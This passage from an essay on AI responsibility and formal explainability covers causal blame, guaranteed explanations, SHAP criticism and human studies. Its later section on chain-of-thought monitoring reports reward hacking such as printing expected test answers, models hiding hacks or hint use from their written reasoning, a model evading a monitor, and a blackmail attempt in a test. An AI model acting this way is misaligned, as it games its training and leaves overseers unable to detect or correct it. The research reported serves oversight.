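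Causal analysis can sometimes clear an operator altogether, as in the earlier example of a safety driver whose brake pedal is disconnected. In Tempe the pedal worked, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, so any reasonable model would include the driver among the causes. The analysis would also include the software, the disabled brakes and the poor supervision, so a prosecutor or a journalist would have to give a reason for passing over them. This is useful, but the Tempe investigators identified these causes without a formal model, and the driver still received the criminal blame.

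### What chooses among the causes

Who is responsible depends on which norm is applied to the list of causes. In the two-car crash, the follower is responsible under the driving rules because it kept too short a gap. Some economists would place liability on whoever could have prevented the crash at the lowest cost, which is probably also the follower. If the lead driver had braked hard to frighten the car behind, the lead driver would also be responsible under a rule against dangerous driving. Under a rule that a car's maker pays for any crash in self-driving mode, liability would depend only on who was driving, not on the list. Hu and colleagues' formula for AI agents uses causal analysis to calculate the agents' numbers and a foresight test to determine which agents' numbers count.

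Supporters of causal analysis can accept that responsibility depends on norms and still maintain that norms are useless without facts. Most rules about fault require some causal link between a party's conduct and the harm, so the case against a supplier usually fails if analysis shows that nothing it could have done would have changed the outcome. There are exceptions, since an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake, and an assassin who shoots at a victim is culpable even if another assassin's bullet was the one that killed. But in an ordinary dispute between a car maker, a software supplier and an owner, ruling out one of the three greatly reduces what is left to argue about.

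Nobody knows how often this would happen in practice, because nearly all the evidence so far comes from invented stories, simulated crashes and benchmark logs. Halpern's standard was usefulness, which researchers could test directly. They could stage failures with faults they had planted and recorded, then give the same files to two groups of professional investigators. Only one group would have causal-analysis tools. If the tools help, the group with them should miss fewer planted faults, accuse fewer innocent parties and take no longer. Each failure would need several faults, because a single one would be too easy to find.

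A second test would check whether the result depends on who does the analysis. Several teams would independently build causal models of the same real accident, then compare their lists of causes and responsibility scores. If one team gave the lead car a score of 1/2 and another gave it 1/4, no court should rely on the score, though it might still rely on the causes that all the teams found.

An easier test for AI agents is to repair the step that a method identifies as the cause of a failure and run the team on new tasks of the same kind. If failures become no rarer than after repairing a step chosen at random, the method has identified a plausible cause but not one worth fixing. Even if a method passed all of these tests, a judge could not tell from its results whether the company that wrote the faulty agent or the one that deployed it without a check should pay.

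## Are formal explanations accurate, and do they help?

The reasons a company gives for what its AI agent did could easily be false. A lender may tell an applicant that its program refused a loan because of low income, when the program would have refused the same person at any income. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. Researchers in formal explainability try to prevent this by proving that each explanation is correct for the model that made the decision.

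### Facts that guarantee a decision

An abductive explanation is a set of input facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a set of facts whose change could alter the decision. Let *v* be the actual input, *f* the program and *c* its decision. A set *X* of facts guarantees the decision if

for every input *x*: *x* agrees with *v* on all facts in *X* → *f*(*x*) = *c*

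Changing the facts in a set *Y* could alter the decision if

for some input *x*: *x* agrees with *v* on all facts outside *Y* ∧ *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*

Both kinds of set must also be minimal, which means that removing any fact would leave a set that is no longer an explanation. Another explanation of the same decision may still contain fewer facts. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that some researchers call abductive explanations "sufficient reasons" and contrastive ones "necessary reasons".

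Suppose a shield applies the car-following rule, with the same figures as before, and brakes whenever the gap is smaller than the safe gap. Both cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m apart. The safe gap is 40.4 m, so the shield brakes. Its three inputs are the car's own speed, the gap and the lead car's speed. For now, either speed can be anywhere from 0 to 20 m/s.

To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with all three facts fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each attempt is a query to a verifier, which looks for an input that would stop the shield from braking:

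| Fact to free | Facts still fixed | Verifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead speed | Own speed, gap | No counterexample: the safe gap is at least 40.4 m | Leave it free |
| Own speed | Gap | Counterexample: own speed 18 m/s, lead speed 20 m/s, safe gap 29.4 m | Fix it again |
| Gap | Own speed | Counterexample: gap 41 m, lead speed 20 m/s | Fix it again |

The explanation is therefore that the car was travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. The lead car's speed is irrelevant because the lead car can go no faster than 20 m/s, and a slower speed would only make the safe gap longer.

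To find a contrastive explanation, the program instead starts with all three facts free and fixes them one at a time, as long as some change to the remaining facts could still prevent the braking. If it fixes lead speed and then own speed, changing the gap alone can still prevent the braking, so the gap is a contrastive explanation. If it fixes lead speed and then the gap, own speed is another, because slowing to 18 m/s would also prevent the braking.

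Both searches need only one pass through the facts. If the program can't free a fact while several others are fixed, it can't free that fact later, when fewer are fixed.

### Getting one kind from the other

Every abductive explanation shares at least one fact with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the decision could change while every fact in the abductive explanation stayed the same, and the guarantee would be false. Marques-Silva describes the stronger result that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets containing at least one fact from each contrastive explanation (known as minimal hitting sets), and vice versa.

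In the car example, the two contrastive explanations are the gap alone and the car's own speed alone. Any set that shares a fact with each explanation must contain both the gap and the speed, which together form the abductive explanation found above.

The result is more useful when a decision has several explanations. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income, or who has both savings and a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. The explanations are:

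| Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|
| Income | Income and savings |
| Savings and guarantor | Income and guarantor |

Each set in one column shares at least one fact with each set in the other column. The second abductive explanation is minimal even though the first has fewer facts.

A decision can have a very large number of explanations. Suppose 40 facts are arranged in 20 pairs, and the decision changes only if both facts in some pair change. There are 20 contrastive explanations, but an abductive explanation needs one fact from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million. All are correct, and whoever presents the explanation can choose among them. If an applicant's age and debts were each enough to make a lender refuse a loan, the lender could truthfully mention only the debts.

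### What the guarantee covers

The explanation depends on what values the other inputs could have taken. If the lead car can travel at up to 25 m/s, the car's own speed and the gap no longer guarantee braking, because the safe gap behind a car at 25 m/s is only 26.3 m. The explanation must then include the lead car's speed, even though the actual situation is the same.

A narrower range can also change the answer. If each speed can differ from its actual value by at most 2 m/s, and the gap by at most 2 m, fixing the car's own speed at 20 m/s is enough to guarantee braking. Even if the lead car is travelling at 22 m/s, the fastest the range allows, the safe gap is 35.1 m, and the gap can't exceed 32 m. Fixing the gap and the lead car's speed instead would not guarantee braking, because the car could be travelling at 18 m/s.

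| Range | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|
| Both speeds from 0 to 20 m/s | Own speed and gap |
| Lead speed up to 25 m/s | Own speed, gap and lead speed |
| Every input within 2 m/s or 2 m | Own speed |

All three explanations are accurate for their ranges, but a reader who sees only the last column can't tell what has been ruled out. An explanation should therefore include its ranges, much as a safety proof should include its environment assumptions.

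Setting a range for each input separately may also allow impossible combinations. A guarantee about a loan decision might have to cover a 19-year-old with 30 years' work experience, which can make the explanation longer than necessary. Marques-Silva discusses methods that restrict the search to combinations that can occur, though someone then has to describe those combinations correctly.

The explanation of the shield covers only what the shield does with its inputs, so it would remain true with the worn brakes from earlier. The shield would still brake at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. But the explanation doesn't establish that the gap really was 30 m, or that braking was a good idea.

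### The dispute over SHAP

A more popular way to explain a decision is to score each input by its importance. SHAP, the best-known tool for this, uses the Shapley value, the formula used earlier to divide responsibility among voters. The inputs now take the place of the voters, and the value of a group of inputs is the average prediction when those inputs keep their actual values and the others vary.

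Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that these scores can seriously mislead people. One of their examples has two inputs and four possible cases:

| First input | Second input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The task is to explain the prediction in the top row. The first input guarantees this prediction, so changing the second input alone makes no difference. SHAP scores are calculated from average predictions, which here are 0.75 over all four cases, 1 with the first input fixed, 1.25 with the second fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

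If the first input is added first, it raises the average from 0.75 to 1. If it is added second, it lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These contributions cancel, so its score is 0 even though it is the only relevant input. The second input contributes 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its score is 0.25, which is all of the credit, even though it is irrelevant.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) showed that an irrelevant input can receive the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs, including models whose predictions never change abruptly.

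*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), an earlier paper in the same campaign, anticipated two objections. One is that an input's Shapley value can be defined in other ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that one version measures what happens when someone sets an input to a value, and another what happens when someone only observes that value. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, as they are in the example above, so switching between them doesn't change the scores. Comparing the prediction with a baseline in which both inputs are 0 changes the scores to 0.5 and 1, but the irrelevant input still scores higher.

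A better defence of SHAP is that its score of zero is a correct statement about averages. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on how the method assigns a value to a group of inputs, and that positive and negative contributions can cancel. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading whenever it disagrees with their logical definition of relevance, so part of the dispute is over what the scores should measure. Still, a loan applicant who sees a zero next to "income" will naturally conclude that income made no difference, and that can be false.

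The other objection is that the examples are small and artificial, while SHAP has proved useful in practice. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of this kind, based on discoveries published in leading journals and the original SHAP paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions they have drawn with SHAP.

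They also propose corrected scores, which keep the Shapley formula but change the value of a group of inputs to 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-input example, the first input scores 1 and the second 0. In the braking example, the car's own speed and the gap score 1/2 each, and the lead car's speed scores 0. If the lead car can travel at up to 25 m/s, all three score 1/3.

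Létoffé and colleagues compared rankings from SHAP with rankings from their own tool, nuSHAP, on 11 datasets. They used a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises. The rankings often differed greatly, but the researchers' description of "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the irises and a few other datasets.

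The experiment alone can't show which ranking is better. For these comparisons, nuSHAP also checked its guarantees only on a sample of inputs, so they may not hold for inputs outside it. The logical examples are stronger evidence because they prove that a SHAP score doesn't reliably show whether changing an input could change the decision. They don't show how often this misleads people who use SHAP.

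### Which models can be explained this way

Finding one abductive explanation is quick for some kinds of model. Marques-Silva lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which combine the evidence from each input separately) and monotonic classifiers (in which raising an input never lowers the result). The car's shield is similarly easy to explain, because the safe gap always grows with the car's speed and shrinks with the lead car's speed, so a verifier only has to check the ends of each range.

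Decision trees may need explaining even though anyone can follow the path from the top of the tree to the decision, because the path may include tests that don't matter. In one tree for tic-tac-toe, the path for a certain board tests five squares, although two of them, the right-hand corners, are enough to guarantee the result. Marques-Silva reports that the number of unnecessary tests can be arbitrarily large.

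For random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, finding an explanation with no superfluous facts is hard in theory, but solvers usually work well in practice. For neural networks, it was hard in both theory and practice as of 2022. Finding an explanation with the fewest possible facts is generally harder still, because the program can't stop at the first one with no superfluous facts.

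According to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), VeriX, a standard method for explaining neural networks, makes one verification query for each input feature. An image from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so it needs 784 queries, each of which may be slow. The method in *Space Explanations* needs only one query but produces a different kind of explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its method gives speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks but still has the limits of today's network verifiers.

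Freeing many pixels at once would save time, but two pixels that are each irrelevant alone may matter together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by adding up the pixels' worst-case effects. Suppose a network scores "cat" above "dog" by a proven margin of 5 points, and letting three pixels vary could reduce that margin by at most 2, 2 and 3 points respectively. The program can safely free the first two together, since the margin would fall by at most 4 points, but not all three, since it could fall by 7.

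Boumazouza and colleagues used this approach to produce the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small colour photographs. The explanations are sound, but they may include unnecessary pixels because the worst-case figures can be too pessimistic. *FAME* also includes a way to measure how much larger an explanation is than a truly minimal one.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) narrows the question to one dangerous mistake. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, for example, would be far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign, so the paper's tool, ViTaX, considers only the 60 km/h alternative. It ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score for "60 km/h", then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to *ε* without that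 score overtaking the score for "stop".

It finds this run by repeated halving. With 16 pixels, it might find that the guarantee fails for all 16 and for the top eight, holds for the top four, fails for six and holds for five. For 784 pixels this takes about ten queries instead of 784. The averages over 100 images in each dataset were:

| | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, time | 700 s | 1,536 s |
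| VeriX, inputs in the explanation | 472 | 765 |
| ViTaX, time | 12 s | 47 s |
| ViTaX, inputs in the explanation | 121 | 31 |

VeriX and ViTaX guarantee different things. VeriX finds pixels that keep the decision the same if they stay fixed. ViTaX finds pixels that can change slightly without causing one particular mistake, but the model might still make a different one, such as classifying the sign as "no passing". Wang and colleagues count fewer pixels as better because the explanation is more focused, but a guarantee that allows 31 pixels to change is weaker than one that allows 121 to change, including those 31.

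ViTaX took just over a minute per image on the largest network tested, which had 693,802 parameters. The proof that its explanations are correct assumes a solver that never gives a wrong answer, and the tests on larger networks used a solver called CP-Star. "CP" probably stands for conformal prediction, a statistical technique, in which case the guarantees for those networks hold only with high probability.

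Nobody has produced a guaranteed explanation of this kind for a network the size of a large language model. Text may also raise a more basic difficulty. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) says that no earlier work had addressed whether methods that pick out parts of a string or a graph can always find a sufficient explanation.

### Judging decisions with a learned model

An abductive explanation of a planner can show which inputs guaranteed its decision, but not whether the decision was sensible. To judge that, people need to know what would probably have happened if it had chosen differently. Researchers can learn a small model of the agent's surroundings from recorded runs and use it to compare the available actions.

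One family of algorithms starts with a tree of everything that happened in the recordings and merges points from which the future looks alike. Suppose the lead car braked next in 30 of 100 cases after one sequence of events, and in 40 of 100 cases after another. A typical algorithm, Alergia, treats the two points as different only if

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≥ √(½ ln(2/*α*)) × (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the observed frequencies, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases, and *α* sets how strict the test is. With *α* at 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.27. The frequencies differ by only 0.1, so the algorithm merges the points if their later futures match too. If the second figure had been 70 of 100, it would have kept them apart.

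The result is a compact Markov decision process that a probabilistic model checker can analyse. The analysis might show that, in a certain state, holding speed leads to a crash 8 per cent of the time and braking 1 per cent of the time. An engineer can then say that braking would have reduced the risk by seven percentage points. Cano Córdoba's intention quotient is a similar kind of judgement.

In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) learned such models for standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft. They first grouped similar situations, because the positions and speeds were continuous. The models were accurate enough to compute good ways of controlling the spacecraft, sometimes better than those neural networks had learned. This is decent evidence that a small model can capture what matters in a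 simple simulated world.

Merging can also hide a danger, because with 100 cases at each point, the test above can miss a difference of 25 percentage points. Reliably separating frequencies only five percentage points apart takes about 3,000 cases or more at each point. Rare events are the hardest to learn and often the most important for safety. The learned model describes the agent's surroundings rather than its reasoning, so it can show that a decision was risky but not why the agent made it.

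### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. Its explanations usually come from experiments, such as switching off a part and seeing what changes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations more strictly by using them to prove something about the network and checking how short and how strong the proofs were.

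Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

The models mostly work by giving most attention to the largest number and copying it. A proof can use this by establishing how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one, then how strongly the model favours the number it attends to, and finally that this preference outweighs any interference from the other numbers. Checking combinations of three numbers instead of four reduces the cases from 16.8 million to about 262,000, and some of the proofs were shorter still.

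Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving that a model reaches a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. A mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee or none, but not a false one, because the proof has to hold for the model's actual weights.

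The main obstacle was leftover noise, meaning small effects with no pattern anyone could find. If 1,000 such effects each shift the result up or down by one unit at random, the total shift is typically about 32 units. But a short proof has to allow for all 1,000 shifting it in the same direction, because checking each effect individually would make the proof long again.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to other small networks, which combine two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had given different explanations of how such networks work. Proofs based on the paper's new explanation ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Compact proofs are therefore a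 good way to choose between competing explanations of a network.

In a 2024 essay, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center suggested a different response to the noise. Researchers would treat effects without a known pattern as random and accept an estimate instead of a proof. This might work for much larger networks, but an unnoticed pattern could make the estimate wrong, whereas a proof would still be correct but might establish less.

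### Do guaranteed explanations help people?

A passenger learns that the car braked because it was travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m. At 19 m/s with a gap of 35 m behind the same car, it wouldn't brake, because the safe gap would be 34.8 m, but the passenger can't work that out from the explanation. The contrastive explanations don't help either, since they identify the gap and own speed as things to change but don't give the size of the change.

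A common test of whether people understand a system is whether they can predict its decisions in new cases. Researchers in formal explainability rarely use this test. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* accepts that interpretability is subjective and measures it by how little information an explanation uses. Boumazouza and colleagues compare explanations by size and running time. Wang and colleagues add measures of how the network responds to changes, but none of the measures in these papers involves human participants.

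Explainability research outside formal methods rarely tests explanations on people either. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, or 0.7 per cent, had tested an explanation method on people.

The closest evidence about abductive explanations comes from studies of Anchors, a tool that looks for facts that make a decision very likely to stay the same, without proving that it will. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, tested it in 2018 on 26 people who had studied machine learning. The participants predicted a model's decisions faster and more accurately with Anchors than with scores for each input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected more than 2,100 predictions from trained students, using text and tables of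 data, and found no clear benefit from Anchors. Scores from LIME, another popular tool, did help with tables. So it is far from certain that a set of sufficient facts is the easiest kind of explanation to use, even when it is proved correct.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested explanations close to the contrastive kind. Their 127 participants predicted the decisions of a simple program that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some saw what-if explanations, which described what would have changed the decision, some saw causal explanations, and a control group saw neither. The what-if explanations led to more accurate predictions than no explanation, but not more accurate than the causal ones. Participants still found the what-if explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more. They also found facts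 with a few categories easier to understand than continuous quantities, and all three inputs to the car's shield are continuous.

Formal specifications, like formal explanations, are supposed to be readable by people. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether a set of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it win a simple game. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve the rules whether or not they were adequate, and those who knew formal methods were especially overconfident. In a 2024 follow-up, Hurley and colleagues tried active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, and neither version made a significant difference. Both studies tested rules for a whole game rather than reasons for one decision,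 but they suggest that logically precise statements are not necessarily easy to understand.

The wording of an explanation can matter as well as its content. In a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues, 63 surgeons and other physicians estimated how much blood to prepare for operations, saw a program's recommendation and could then revise their estimates. The study measured how far they moved towards the recommendation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 with the chart and an explanation in clinical language. The chart and explanation together persuaded doctors more than the chart alone, but this doesn't show that their decisions improved, since an explanation can also persuade people to accept bad advice.

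None of these experiments compared a guaranteed explanation with an unguaranteed one for the same decision, so there is very little direct evidence that the guarantee itself helps anyone. The guarantee may matter most to people with reason to distrust whoever supplies the explanation, such as an applicant in dispute with a lender. An expert acting for the applicant could check a guaranteed explanation against the model instead of trusting the lender.

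People also ask follow-up questions. Drawing on social science, Winikoff argues in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and expect an answer that leaves out what they already know. In one example, an investigator asks a self-driving car why it didn't stop for a pedestrian. The car answers that another vehicle was close behind and that it could not perform another manoeuvre. The investigator discovers only after further questions that the image software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human, because packages were in the way. An explanation of the braking software alone, even if guaranteed to be correct, would not have mentioned the packages.

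## Where the three requirements conflict

A fuller explanation could have told that investigator about the packages sooner, and might have helped engineers prevent the next crash. But the requirements can also conflict. A company that penalizes a model for reporting its own misconduct may get fewer reports without reducing the misconduct, and an engineer who expects to be blamed for a mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it.

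Some conflicts are logical, and no amount of money or goodwill lets a system meet both requirements in full. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* mentions an example from outside the three requirements, that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people reoffend, and the program flags 50, 40 of them correctly. In the second group 20 reoffend, and it flags 20, 16 of them correctly. In both groups it catches 80 per cent of those who reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the people who don't reoffend in the first group (10 of 50) and only 5 per cent in the second (4 of 80). If the groups reoffend at different rates, any useful program that sometimes flags the wrong person will treat them unequally on at least one of these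 measures.

A conflict over resources is milder, because more time, money or computing power would ease it. In a conflict of incentives, a system could meet both requirements, but someone benefits from undermining one of them.

### Punishing a model for what it writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch misconduct such as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that just prints the answers the tests expect.

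It is tempting to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions such a trick. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt passes 60 per cent of the time, a trick always passes, and mentioning the trick costs 0.5. The average rewards are:

| Conduct | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trick, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
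| Trick, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, so this penalty discourages the model from mentioning tricks but not from using them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did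 not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone reading the reasoning could still have caught about 80 of the 126, but would have missed about four times as many as at the start.

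Written reasoning was incomplete even without such a penalty. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of cases showed signs, detected by the tool, that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test. In most of those evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this.

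Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, give the best reason to think that the conflict is one of incentives. They reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, which they measure by mutual information:

*I*(reasoning; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

*H* measures uncertainty. If two outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals the output removes the whole bit, while boilerplate removes none of it. The method needs no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. Three models with degraded reasoning, one of which had learned to evade a monitor, all became easier to monitor when the method was applied. But reasoning can predict an output perfectly and still leave out why the model produced it.

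*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids any training against its monitors and urging other developers to preserve readable reasoning too. Avoiding such training may not be enough to keep models easy to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research in which reinforcement learning could give models more control over what they write, while better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one such architecture, "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the usual sequential thinking. The OpenAI team expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Developers who want to keep reasoning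 readable may therefore have to give up some performance as well as a convenient training signal.

Formal methods help when engineers can specify the misconduct. If they prove that a coding agent cannot edit the test files, the agent gains nothing by trying, and developers don't need to penalise it for reasoning about doing so. A rule against printing the expected answers is harder to specify, because a legitimate program may also contain a table of answers. Developers still depend on the agent's reasoning to detect that kind of cheating, even though they are tempted to penalise the reasoning.

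### Explanations that persuade too well

A doctor or pilot who supervises an AI system makes it safer only by rejecting its bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation whether or not it was right. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found the same with a language model in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). People relied less on the model's incorrect answers when it gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

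An explanation that makes people more likely to accept a program's advice, whether good or bad, can still improve decisions on average. Suppose a program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept its advice. They now accept good advice in 90 more cases and bad advice in 10 more. The explanation does net harm if accepting bad advice does more than nine times as much harm as accepting good advice does good, which is quite possible in an operating theatre.

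The evidence from medicine is mixed. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from an ordinary AI model and some from a deliberately biased one, with or without images highlighting what had influenced the model:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% |
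|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not make the biased advice more harmful, but they failed at one of their main purposes, exposing bias. AI supervisors may be vulnerable too. Exame reports that in a British government test, a model checking another model's actions missed 19 per cent of violations, and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning.

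Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies with 731 people, mostly using maze-solving tasks, explanations reduced over-reliance if they made the advice much easier to check. A highlighted route through a difficult maze does this because anyone can trace it. People seem to accept bad advice partly because checking it takes effort, so I would class this as a conflict over effort.

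A machine-checked explanation saves people only the effort of checking whether the explanation fits the model. The check doesn't cover the car's sensors, and a passenger who hears the word "proved" may be less likely to watch the road.

### Blame and incident reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

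The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before passing on the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the regulator can still investigate using evidence from elsewhere.

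Denmark's experience gives an idea of how many reports fear had suppressed. In 2001 it made reporting confidential and free of punishment for air traffic controllers, and made failure to report an offence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group, says that the controllers' employer received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. An increase that large almost certainly reflects more reporting rather than more dangerous flying. The new duty to report probably accounts for some of it, so the figures don't isolate the effect of removing punishment.

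Accountability also gives people reasons to improve. Cranefield and Oren quote Bovens's argument that possible sanctions motivate officials to look for better ways of working, and that a public process teaches others what is expected of them. The aviation schemes keep much of this benefit because they protect the person who reports a mistake but still require the airline to fix it. The conflict therefore comes from incentives, and institutions have eased it without new mathematics.

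Formal methods could help a little. A car can automatically record every moment when its gap falls below the safe distance, so nobody has to volunteer that information. But a monitor won't detect that an engineer has begun to doubt the assumed braking figure. If engineers' doubts can be used against them once they are in signed records, they may stop writing them down. The records would then be less informative, even though nobody could forge them.

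### Disclosures that create risk

To judge whether an AI company is acting safely, the public may need facts that would also help its rivals build dangerous systems sooner. This problem arose in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research.

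Readers can't check much of this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

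Part of this conflict is inherent, since anyone who wants to speed up research can use a published account of exactly what makes it faster. The conflict is worse because the company that decides what is too dangerous to publish also profits from secrecy. Fear of embarrassment can also discourage disclosure. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model had attempted blackmail in a test, Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* suggested that the backlash might make other companies less open.

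A trusted reviewer can ease the conflict by reading material the public can't see. METR has shown some willingness to contradict the companies that give it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version of an August risk report understated the acceleration in AI development.

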